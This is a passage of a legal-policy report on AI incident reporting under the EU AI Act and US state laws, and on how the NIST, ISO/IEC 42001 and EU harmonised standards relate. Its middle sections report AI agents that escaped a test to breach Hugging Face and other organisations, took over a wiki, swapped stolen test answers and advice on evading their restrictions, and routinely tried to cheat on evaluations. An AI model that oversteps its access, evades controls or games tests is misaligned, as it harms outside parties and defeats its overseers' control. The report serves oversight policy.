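Only the last category requires no actual harm.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
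|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since 1 January 2026 | From the beginning of 2027 | From the beginning of 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger an appropriate authority such as the police | An office within the Department of Financial Services | A state agency |

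The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "safety incidents", which included a model's autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Reports would have gone to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the Act aligned the definition with California's and changed who receives the reports. The older text would not have required showing that a model had deceived anyone, a difference that mattered in 2026.

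The state laws and the AI Act would treat the ranking program differently. If a language model led 50 employers to disadvantage 3,000 women, that could be a serious incident under Article 3(49) of the Act. It would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because it caused no injury and falls far short of a catastrophe. If a model deceived its developer in a sufficiently alarming way, the deception could be reportable in California even if it harmed nobody, but probably not under the literal text of the Act.

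State reports can also be much less detailed than reports under the Code. Arnold and Llerena describe the required contents as little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. California also requires the developer to state why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) treats incident disclosure as one of its main topics, but creates no duty to disclose. It defines an AI incident much as the OECD does. The profile, published in July 2024, noted that no formal channels for reporting AI incidents existed and that the people running public databases decided case by case what to include. It suggests recording errors, near misses and negative impacts, and reviewing the organisation's response after each incident. It also suggests a minimum set of fields for a report, such as the date, a description, the impact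 and the people affected. A developer that followed the profile would record events well below any legal threshold for reporting, but could keep that record private.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of their cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI's models compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Arnold and Llerena report that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. Earlier that year, OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit.

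The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), an AFP report, describes about 18,000 messages in which the agents shared answers to test questions and advice on evading their restrictions. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) dates the incident to May, before the Hugging Face breach, though the public learned of it only after the breach.

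| Date in 2026 | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its own models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the breach |
| 4 September | Independent researchers reveal the takeover of the wiki |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the takeover and promises a framework for disclosing such events |
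| 7 September | The Commission says that it has received an incident report |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes the framework, along with further cases |

In both cases, someone outside OpenAI told the public first. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and could describe it, although it didn't name the company behind it. The owner of a dormant wiki was less likely to notice anything.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI from the start treated the Hugging Face event as a security incident and the wiki event as misalignment, meaning that its models behaved in ways it had not intended. Although security teams have long-standing routines for telling those affected, there was no similar routine for misalignment, which may partly explain OpenAI's silence about the wiki. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI has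 filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but accounts conflict on whether it also reported the wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 7 September that OpenAI had reported the wiki, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, but he wouldn't disclose when the report had arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki.

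Regnier's sentence as quoted by AFP, "We have indeed received an incident report", doesn't name the incident, so reporters may have understood it in different ways. El Financiero's *Incidentes de OpenAI levantan alertas en la Comisión Europea*, which carries an AFP story from 11 September, mistakenly describes Hugging Face as a German wiki. The public record therefore doesn't establish which version is right.

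Euractiv's article concerned a third event. Independent researchers had revealed that in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The researchers claimed that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI said that it couldn't confirm this claim and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the event but had received no formal report.

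### Whether OpenAI had to report

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Centre for European Policy), Küsters argues that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, while Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models on the market. He concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the event to the AI Office.

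Küsters considers this gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they release it. He compares AI testing with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The comparison is apt because a test flight can harm people on the ground, just as the Hugging Face breach harmed a company that had no part in the test.

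The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers disagree about what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Arguably, the test takes place in real-world conditions once the model escapes. However, Article 3 defines real-world testing as testing a *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended an attack on Hugging Face.

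A better argument for applying the Act is that the exemption covers research, and breaking into another company's servers isn't research just because it began with research. This reading would fit the exemption's purpose, which is to let companies experiment before anyone else is exposed to the results. No court has ruled on this yet.

Even without Article 2(8), the unreleased model might not be covered. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house.

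Recital 97 of the Act supports that warning. It says that the duties on models don't apply when a model is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. By implication, a developer that uses an unreleased model to run part of its commercial service may well have those duties. The recital is harder to apply to a model that a developer is only testing.

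The case for a reporting duty is simpler for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the breach. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, by DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology firms, stresses that Sol is a released product in Europe and that its provider must report serious incidents. If Sol was already on the market at the time of the test, Article 2(8) no longer clearly exempted tests of it. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible, but Article 3(49) also covers indirect causes, so it could be enough that the breach would probably not have happened without Sol.

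Whether either event is reportable also depends on the kind of harm it caused. Fischer and Presta consider it arguable that the Hugging Face breach did not cause a qualifying harm, because it killed or injured no one, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. They add that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch consider the breach reportable.

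The wiki is a weaker case, and Hennis finds it hard to fit under any of the four kinds of harm. The closest fit is probably serious harm to property, since thousands of messages from agents could make a wiki unusable. But this wiki was dormant, and an administrator can delete messages.

| Question | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Was a model on the EU market involved? | Yes, if Sol was on sale at the time | Not publicly known |
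| Does the research exemption apply? | Disputed | Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has addressed this publicly |
| Did it cause harm under Article 3(49)? | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Which deadline in the Code fits? | Five days, as a cybersecurity breach | None clearly |
| Was it reportable in California? | No, according to state officials | Only if it met every condition of the fourth category |

The Code is clearer than the Act on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI is a full signatory, and Commitment 9 covers incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. If the five-day limit applied, the first report was due no later than 26 July, because OpenAI had publicly attributed the attack to its models on 21 July. The wiki takeover has no comparable deadline because no category fits it. Only the Act's standard of "undue delay" could apply, and only if the takeover was a serious incident.

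OpenAI's notification to the AI Office doesn't prove that the law required it. Hennis thinks a narrow reading of the law would have been awkward for a company that had just promised to disclose more. Euractiv, by contrast, believes OpenAI reported only the Hugging Face breach and infers that the company may read the duty rather narrowly.

### Why California did not require a report

Arnold and Llerena examine whether the Hugging Face breach meets the state definition. They rule out the three categories that require actual harm and divide the fourth into three elements.

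The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may also have used every available means without trying to hide anything, and it isn't clear from the public facts which is true. The event arguably took place outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, because OpenAI was testing the models' abilities on a contained task, not whether they would attack a real company. Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish, because the breach caused no injuries and limited financial damage, far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.

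They conclude that the state laws may well not cover the breach. California's officials reached the same conclusion, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September GovAI brief by Zaheed Kara. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in effect.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the definition in the state laws requires a developer to know too much before it has to report. A developer often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or whether its behaviour points to a greater risk of catastrophe, until someone has investigated, and a report should help to start that investigation. The criticism seems right, and it also applies to the wiki. Agents that exchange advice on evading restrictions come closer to subverting a developer's controls than anything in the Hugging Face case, yet the developer could still decide by itself that the catastrophic risk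 had not materially increased.

### The Commission's requests and possible investigations

Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose models had also been involved in hacks (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). Two days later the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. On 29 August its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information, according to Huxiu.

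The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. They cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office sent them after it judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

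The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although some accounts already call the matter an investigation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was still assessing both companies' replies. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) writes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that proceedings could open in December, though the decision may slip into January.

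In a formal case, the Commission could find a breach of Article 55 without deciding whether anyone owed it a report, because the article also requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to secure their models. The Commission would still have to address the research exemption, which excludes an activity from the whole Act.

The incidents took place before the Commission gained its new powers in August 2026, but the duties in Article 55 had applied since August 2025. The companies are likely to question whether the Commission can penalise conduct from before it had those powers.

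### Lower thresholds and shorter reports

Without a clear duty to report incidents, companies choose when to disclose them and to whom. Fischer and Presta give two further examples from 2026. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then sent the message to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the Australian case and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

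Arnold and Llerena propose a threshold based on what an authority could learn. Developers would report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or cybersecurity, or exposed a safety or security failure. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even if they harmed nobody. Both of OpenAI's incidents would clearly qualify. In return, most reports could be light, and only the narrow categories in today's laws would require more demanding disclosure. GovAI likewise recommends that mandatory reports include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

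One objection is again that the authority would receive too many reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer ran 200,000 test tasks in a quarter and its models tried to get around a restriction in 0.5% of them, reporting every attempt would produce 1,000 reports from that company alone. Nearly all of them would be about attempts that the developer's controls had stopped.

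Another objection is that "unexpected" depends on what the developer expected. A company that had seen its agents misbehave before could say it had expected the next case. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events should stop being reportable once people understand them well, and they want regulators to have limited powers to adjust the scope. That makes sense for minor cheating, but requiring reports of attacks on outsiders would be safer, however familiar those attacks become.

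### Periodic reports

Periodic reports would reduce the number of notifications. In the example, the developer would send one quarterly summary of the 1,000 attempts, grouped by type, and separate reports on the few that succeeded. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that a regular schedule saves time and removes the incentive to rush a risk assessment just before a model's release. In California, large developers already send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

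The drawback of quarterly reporting is that the authority might not learn of an attack on 2 January until the end of March. The victim may need help much sooner, and other companies may have the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reports for a small group of the most severe events. They believe developers could report many other incidents, including those like the Hugging Face breach, on a more relaxed timetable. Where a detailed report would interfere with the response, they suggest that the company send a simple notice first and the details once it has resolved the incident.

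Their placement of the Hugging Face incident in the slower group is debatable. The attack had already harmed an outside company, and for five days after Hugging Face announced it, the public didn't know whose models were responsible. OpenAI could easily have written a three-sentence notice. The Code handles this case better because it calls for a short first report within days, followed by updates.

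Reporting rules can also discourage testing. If a duty to report arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the company can avoid that duty by testing less often or less rigorously. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour to protect companies that report early and candidly. A badly designed safe harbour could shield a reckless developer, so the authority should remain free to act on evidence from other sources.

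### Confidentiality and outside scrutiny

A candid report may describe a security weakness that others could exploit, or an ability that competitors would like to copy. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules and would let companies anonymise and combine some reports. They also criticise state laws that restrict what an agency may pass on. If a report about a dangerous model stays in a state office with no power over national security, the public gets little benefit from the work the developer did to write it. Article 78(5) of the AI Act partly addresses this problem by allowing the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU under suitable agreements.

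The case against strict confidentiality comes largely from the same events. Arnold and Llerena found outside experts invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face breach, and independent researchers revealed the wiki. If OpenAI had sent the AI Office a confidential report on the wiki in May, European officials would have known months earlier, but the researchers and developers who could learn from it might never have heard of it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a short account of each serious event once the company has fixed the weakness, and to keep the technical details confidential for longer.

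Publication doesn't help much if the account is incomplete. Arnold and Llerena list questions they would want answered about the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape from, how OpenAI noticed, how long it took and whether similar incidents had come before. A company has reason to answer some of these questions more fully than others. GovAI therefore recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU rules don't require. GovAI also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring them to carry out the fixes they promise.

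Independent investigators need access to confidential models and records, and few people have both the necessary skills and enough independence from the companies. OpenAI voluntarily allowed a third party, METR, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. GovAI considers the investigation useful but notes that its limited scope left important questions unanswered. If investigators need a company's consent for access, the company can decide which questions they are able to answer.

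## Whether compliance with one framework satisfies another

A company that follows one framework may still fall short of another, and EU law has its own rules on what counts as a substitute for the AI Act's requirements. Vendors that have to document, log and report under several texts have good reason to want a single set of controls that meets them all, and compliance tools and consultancies often promise one for the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The promise is partly sound, because one accuracy test can supply figures for all three.

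### What a crosswalk matches

A crosswalk is a table that lists each item of one framework beside the items of another on the same subject. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists a dozen, including one that has since been replaced by a later version. NIST wrote only some of them. Microsoft wrote the one for ISO/IEC 42001, and INCITS/AI, a US committee on AI standards, wrote those for several other ISO standards. NIST staff check that each crosswalk reflects the NIST framework accurately, but a listing doesn't mean that NIST endorses the other text or that either text fully covers the other.

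Microsoft's crosswalk, also on NIST's site, uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the published standard. It pairs GOVERN 1.5 with clauses 8.2 to 8.4. Under GOVERN 1.5, an organisation plans regular reviews of its risk management process, with defined roles and a set frequency. The clauses cover assessing risks, treating them and assessing a system's impact. Both concern risk management, but a company could assess the ranking program's risks every year without ever checking whether its assessment method works. The standard's clauses on internal audit and management review look like a closer match.

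The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management, is much coarser. It lists several clause headings beside NIST's entire Govern function and repeats some of them beside the Map function. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so a match with it can't show that a company has met a requirement.

In January 2023, NIST published a comparison that relates its framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as transparency and fairness, to the proposed AI Act. Lawmakers adopted the final Act more than a year later and amended it in 2026. The comparison also concerns the qualities an AI system should have, so vendors can't use it to find the deadline for reporting an incident.

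Crosswalks are still useful. The one for ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339, two standards on the AI life cycle and AI applications, explains that their drafters and NIST worked independently, and aims to show what the texts have in common. Crosswalks do this well, so a vendor facing a new framework can use one to decide which of its existing documents to open first, but it still has to read both provisions.

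### Figures on the overlap

*EU AI Act: AI Adoption Controls Framework* (Saxton, 2026) compares 31 items from the Act with Saxton's own set of controls. He finds that his controls meet 17 items directly and 13 partly, and he deliberately leaves out the remaining one. Coverage is therefore 55% if only direct matches count and 97% if partial matches count too. A partial match might mean that the vendor has an incident plan but no deadline in it, so the plan would not ensure that a report is filed on time.

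*EU AI Act / NIST AI RMF / ISO 42001*, an online tool, maps 30 controls across the three frameworks and identifies five "true gaps", meaning duties under the AI Act with no equivalent in the other two texts. Compliance with those texts may also fall short on other duties, because an equivalent can require much less than the Act does.

Both are one-off mappings with no tested method. Saxton drafted his with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it himself the next day. Both also contain outdated law. Saxton's table still describes the AI literacy duty as ensuring that staff are sufficiently literate, although the Digital Omnibus had replaced that wording in July, and the online tool still gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties. A more convincing study would have two people independently compare who each duty applies to, what triggers it, what it requires and when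 it is due, then report how often they agreed.

### The duties side by side

The following table makes that comparison for the main duties. It has a row for each duty under the AI Act, but only one row each for ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, because the answer for each hardly varies from duty to duty.

| Duty | Who must act | Trigger | Required content | Recipient | Deadline | Retention | Maximum sanction |
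|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Provider | Sale or first use of a high-risk system | Annex IV | Authorities, on request | Before sale or use | 10 years | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Provider | The same | List in Art. 13 | Deployer | With the system | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation | The same |
| Notice to applicants (Art. 26(11)) | Deployer | Use in decisions about people | That a high-risk system is in use | Applicants | Not specified | Not specified | The same |
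| Human oversight (Arts. 14 and 26) | Provider designs, deployer assigns people | Sale, then use | Five abilities, suitable overseers | Nobody | Before sale, then throughout use | Not specified | The same |
| Logs (Arts. 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Relevant events | Events that help to detect risks and monitor the system | Authorities, on request | Automatic | At least 6 months | The same |
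| Monitoring (Art. 72) | Provider | Release | Plan, data on performance | Authorities, through the technical documentation | Continuous | 10 years for the plan | See below |
| Incidents, high-risk systems (Art. 73) | Provider, sometimes deployer | Serious incident with a likely link to the system | Facts, then investigation | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | At most 2, 10 or 15 days | Not specified | See below |
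| Incidents, models with systemic risk (Art. 55) | Model provider | Serious incident | Relevant information, possible corrective measures | AI Office | Without undue delay | 5 years under the Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| All of these in ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation that adopts it | Mostly its own procedures | What it determines | Whom it determines | Its own | Its own | Loss of the certificate |
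| All of these in the NIST framework | Whoever the organisation assigns | Its decision to use the framework | Outcomes it chooses to pursue | Mostly open | None | None | None |

A vendor can tell whether two requirements differ in substance or only in wording by asking whether the same record would satisfy both. The vendor's test report, with its accuracy figures by group, would be useful to an authority, to an ISO auditor and to anyone who checks the vendor's work against MEASURE 2.11. The three texts differ only in the terms they use to describe such a report. "Post-market monitoring" in the Act and the "monitoring plan" in MANAGE 4.1 also refer to much the same activity.

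Both the Act and control A.6.2.7 of ISO/IEC 42001 use the term "technical documentation", but only the Act specifies what it must contain. A vendor that sees no need to explain its choice of metrics could therefore leave the explanation out and pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but its documentation would breach the Act.

Differences in deadlines, retention periods and recipients are substantive. For example, a plan to warn customers "in due course" does not satisfy a requirement to report to the authorities within two days, even if the plan is relabelled.

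Conversely, a vendor that meets every duty in the Act could still fail an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and leave much of the NIST framework unimplemented. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system but doesn't expressly require the internal audits and management reviews that ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes. The NIST framework calls for measures of uncertainty and for appeals by affected people.

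A vendor can sensibly write one set of controls that meets all three texts by taking the strictest rule on each point. That usually means the Act's deadlines and content requirements, plus a few additions from the other two. Implementing ISO/IEC 42001 alone does not guarantee that the vendor also meets the Act and the NIST framework.

### Presumption of conformity

EU law has a formal procedure for treating compliance with a standard as compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 40 in its request to the European standards bodies, if a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, or part of one, whose reference is in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers.

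The Commission asks the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write a standard. Their committees draft it, and the national members comment and vote on it. The standard gains its legal effect only if the Commission then decides to cite it in the Official Journal.

Suppose an authority doubts that the ranking program logs enough. A vendor that followed a cited logging standard can point to it, and the authority has to show why the program still falls short. Without such a standard, the vendor has to explain why the events it chose to log satisfy Article 12. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the vendor may well succeed, but it will need more evidence and will have less certainty in advance.

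The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so a provider can't rely on a logging standard in a dispute about accuracy. Under Article 82, an authority can require measures even against a system that complies with the Act if the system still presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act, even though it is now also a European standard. The Commission has a good reason not to cite it for Articles 9 to 15. Those articles set requirements for each high-risk system, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only an organisation's processes. A certified vendor could sell one program that finds 82% of suitable applicants and another that finds 40%.

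The consultancy Elevate Consult counts 38 controls under nine objectives in ISO/IEC 42001, and a certified company may exclude some of them in its Statement of Applicability. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system can adapt human oversight to the system's risks but can't declare Article 14 inapplicable.

The general-purpose Code of Practice doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act either, so the AI Office doesn't have to assume that a signatory complied. The European Parliament's research service notes that the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

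The Act contains two other routes, though neither helps the vendor with its existing certificate. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when suitable standards are missing, and these give the same presumption. The Digital Omnibus added a rule for regulated products (Article 2(13) in Osborne Clarke's text). It lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where EU product law already provides equal or better protection, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

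Article 2(13) shows how EU law tests for equivalence, although it doesn't cover recruitment software. The Commission must compare the level of protection for each requirement, and it does so in a binding act. A crosswalk, which anyone can publish, compares only the subjects that the frameworks cover.

### The European standards in preparation

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By late October 2026 they had finished one of the requested standards.

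That standard is EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July and already called it the first harmonised standard for the Act. The Commission's citation took effect only on 14 October, so a vendor that adopted the standard in August got no legal benefit from it until then.

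EN 18286 supports compliance with Article 17. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the draft turned that article into concrete controls on governance, documentation and evidence, which companies can implement and auditors can check. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is written for providers that must comply with the Act, so their freedom to choose their own objectives matters less.

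The legal effect of the citation is less clear than the announcement suggests. The Commission's request applies the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, not Article 17, so on a narrow reading a quality management standard can't trigger it. In practice, an authority would struggle to argue that a vendor breached Article 17 by following a standard that the Commission had cited under the Act for this purpose. But EN 18286, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's processes, so complying with it can't show that the ranking program treats women fairly.

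| Standard | Subject | Relevant article | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In preparation |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft, with publication planned for May 2027 |
| Other parts of the same framework | Transparency and human oversight | 13 and 14 | In preparation |
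| EN ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | None | Published, but not cited under the Act |

A standard written for the Act can go further on logging than a general one. CEN's draft *prEN 18229-1* explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be sufficient for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Control A.6.2.8 of ISO/IEC 42001 sets no such goal for event logs.

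An annex to the draft links its clauses to the Act. This differs from a crosswalk because CEN wrote the clauses to fit the law, and the Commission will examine the link before it cites the standard. Some of the draft's requirements refer to the standards on quality management, risk management and general AI logging, so a vendor needs all three to apply the draft in full.

Following the logging standard in 2027 will not create a presumption that people can effectively oversee a vendor's program, because a separate part covers human oversight.

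The delay in harmonised standards doesn't change the self-assessment procedure for recruitment software. But under Article 43, providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body.

CEN and CENELEC are private associations, but the standards they write can come close to having the force of law once the Commission cites them. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are written. That seems fair, because a trade union that wants to dispute a ranking program's compliance may first have to dispute a standard whose drafting it could not follow.

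Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation, which the Act refers to in its definition of a harmonised standard. The proposal doesn't affect the standards above unless lawmakers adopt it.

### What happens to those who fall short

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026. However, they can't fine anyone over the ranking program for breaching the high-risk duties until December 2027.

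Article 99 sets three levels of fine for companies. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most breaches by providers and deployers, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The lower figure applies to smaller firms, so a vendor with 40 employees and a turnover of €6 million could be fined at most €180,000 for defective technical documentation. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million.

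Article 99(4) lists the provider's duty to have a quality management system, which under Article 17 must include procedures for monitoring high-risk systems and reporting incidents. It doesn't list the duties to monitor and report themselves. A provider with no reporting procedure can therefore face the 3% fine, but it is less certain whether a provider that has a good procedure and ignores it once can.

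Article 101 sets the same maximum of €15 million or 3% for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can also fine them for withholding information or refusing access to a model for evaluation.

For a small vendor with only one product, losing the market could be far worse than a fine. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and doesn't comply, Article 79 allows it to order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the provider doesn't act, the authority can ban the system or withdraw it from the market.

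An ISO certification body can demand that the vendor correct a failure and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the vendor doesn't, but it can't take the program off the market. Failing to follow the NIST framework has no consequences of its own, but a vendor that falsely advertises that it follows the framework may face deception claims under other laws.

The voluntary frameworks can still help a vendor that has breached the Act. Under Article 99(7), authorities setting a fine consider, among other things, how responsible the company was, given the technical and organisational measures it had taken. Good records of tests and reviews can serve as evidence of those measures, but a certificate without such records is unlikely to persuade the authorities.

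### American laws that refer to the frameworks

Some US state laws give the voluntary frameworks legal effect. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a defence for companies that discover their own violations through an internal review. To use it, a company must substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI.

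A company that follows the NIST framework cannot use the defence if it learns of the violation from the attorney general rather than through an internal review. The law names the Generative AI Profile, not the main framework, so a vendor that relies on version 1.0 of the main framework or on ISO/IEC 42001 has to argue that the document it used counts as another recognised framework. That argument should be easy to make, but the vendor would still have to show that it substantially complied with a text that lets it choose what to do.

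The defence may rarely matter for a ranking program. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. Nobody at the vendor meant the deduction for career breaks to disadvantage women. The vendor might therefore need no defence in Texas, even though the same update is probably a serious incident in the EU.

Colorado tied its rules more closely to both frameworks. Its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, covered high-risk systems, including those used in employment decisions. It offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and complied with the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. The legislature later postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026 amid demands to rewrite it. The 2024 text shows how such a clause works, but it may not reflect Colorado law at the end of 2026.

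California's SB 53 gives standards less legal weight. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework explaining how they incorporate national and international standards, but following a standard doesn't excuse a breach.

A complete defence in an American state has no effect in the EU. Complying with the AI Act does not by itself establish the Texas defence or the original Colorado defence, since neither mentions the Act. A vendor that complies with the Act would have to show that its work also complies with a recognised risk management framework.

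### The vendor with a certificate

Suppose the vendor, based in Ireland, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, has followed the NIST framework carefully, and will first sell its ranking program in January 2028. *NIST AI RMF vs ISO/IEC 42001 Crosswalk*, a practitioner's newsletter, argues that most teams need both frameworks, because NIST offers no formal way to demonstrate control and ISO pays less attention to culture and context. The vendor has used both, so it starts from a better position than most.

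| What the vendor has | What it can reuse for the AI Act | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness tests (MEASURE 2.11) | Accuracy figures for each group | Signed and dated reports, reasons for the metrics |
| Technical documentation (A.6.2.7) | Descriptions of the design and data | Annex IV items that its own procedure omits, ten-year retention |
| Information for users (A.8.2) | Purpose, error rates, advice on overriding the program | The remaining contents of Article 13 |
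| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | The logging software and many of the entries | Events that reveal risks or substantial modifications, retention for at least six months |
| Oversight roles (GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 3.5) | Training material, tests of overseers | Features that let the *employer's* recruiters understand, override and stop the program |
| Monitoring plan (MANAGE 4.1) | Channels for complaints and overrides | A plan that checks compliance with the Act, figures from customers |
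| Incident plan (A.8.4) | Contact lists, a routine for finding causes | The Act's definition of a serious incident, the right authorities, deadlines, the limits on altering the system |
| Certified management system | Document control, responsibilities, internal audits | A strategy for legal compliance and procedures for dealing with authorities, as Article 17 requires |

Some of the Act's steps have no counterpart in either framework. The vendor has to carry out the conformity assessment in Annex VI, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the program in the EU database. A vendor in Boston would also have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

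Some gaps take much longer to close than others. Registration might take a day once the documents are ready, and the vendor can change a retention period with a setting and a few extra disks. The oversight features could take many months, because the vendor has to redesign the recruiters' screen and test whether recruiters catch the program's mistakes. The vendor should start with this work, but one that treats the list as paperwork will probably leave it until last.

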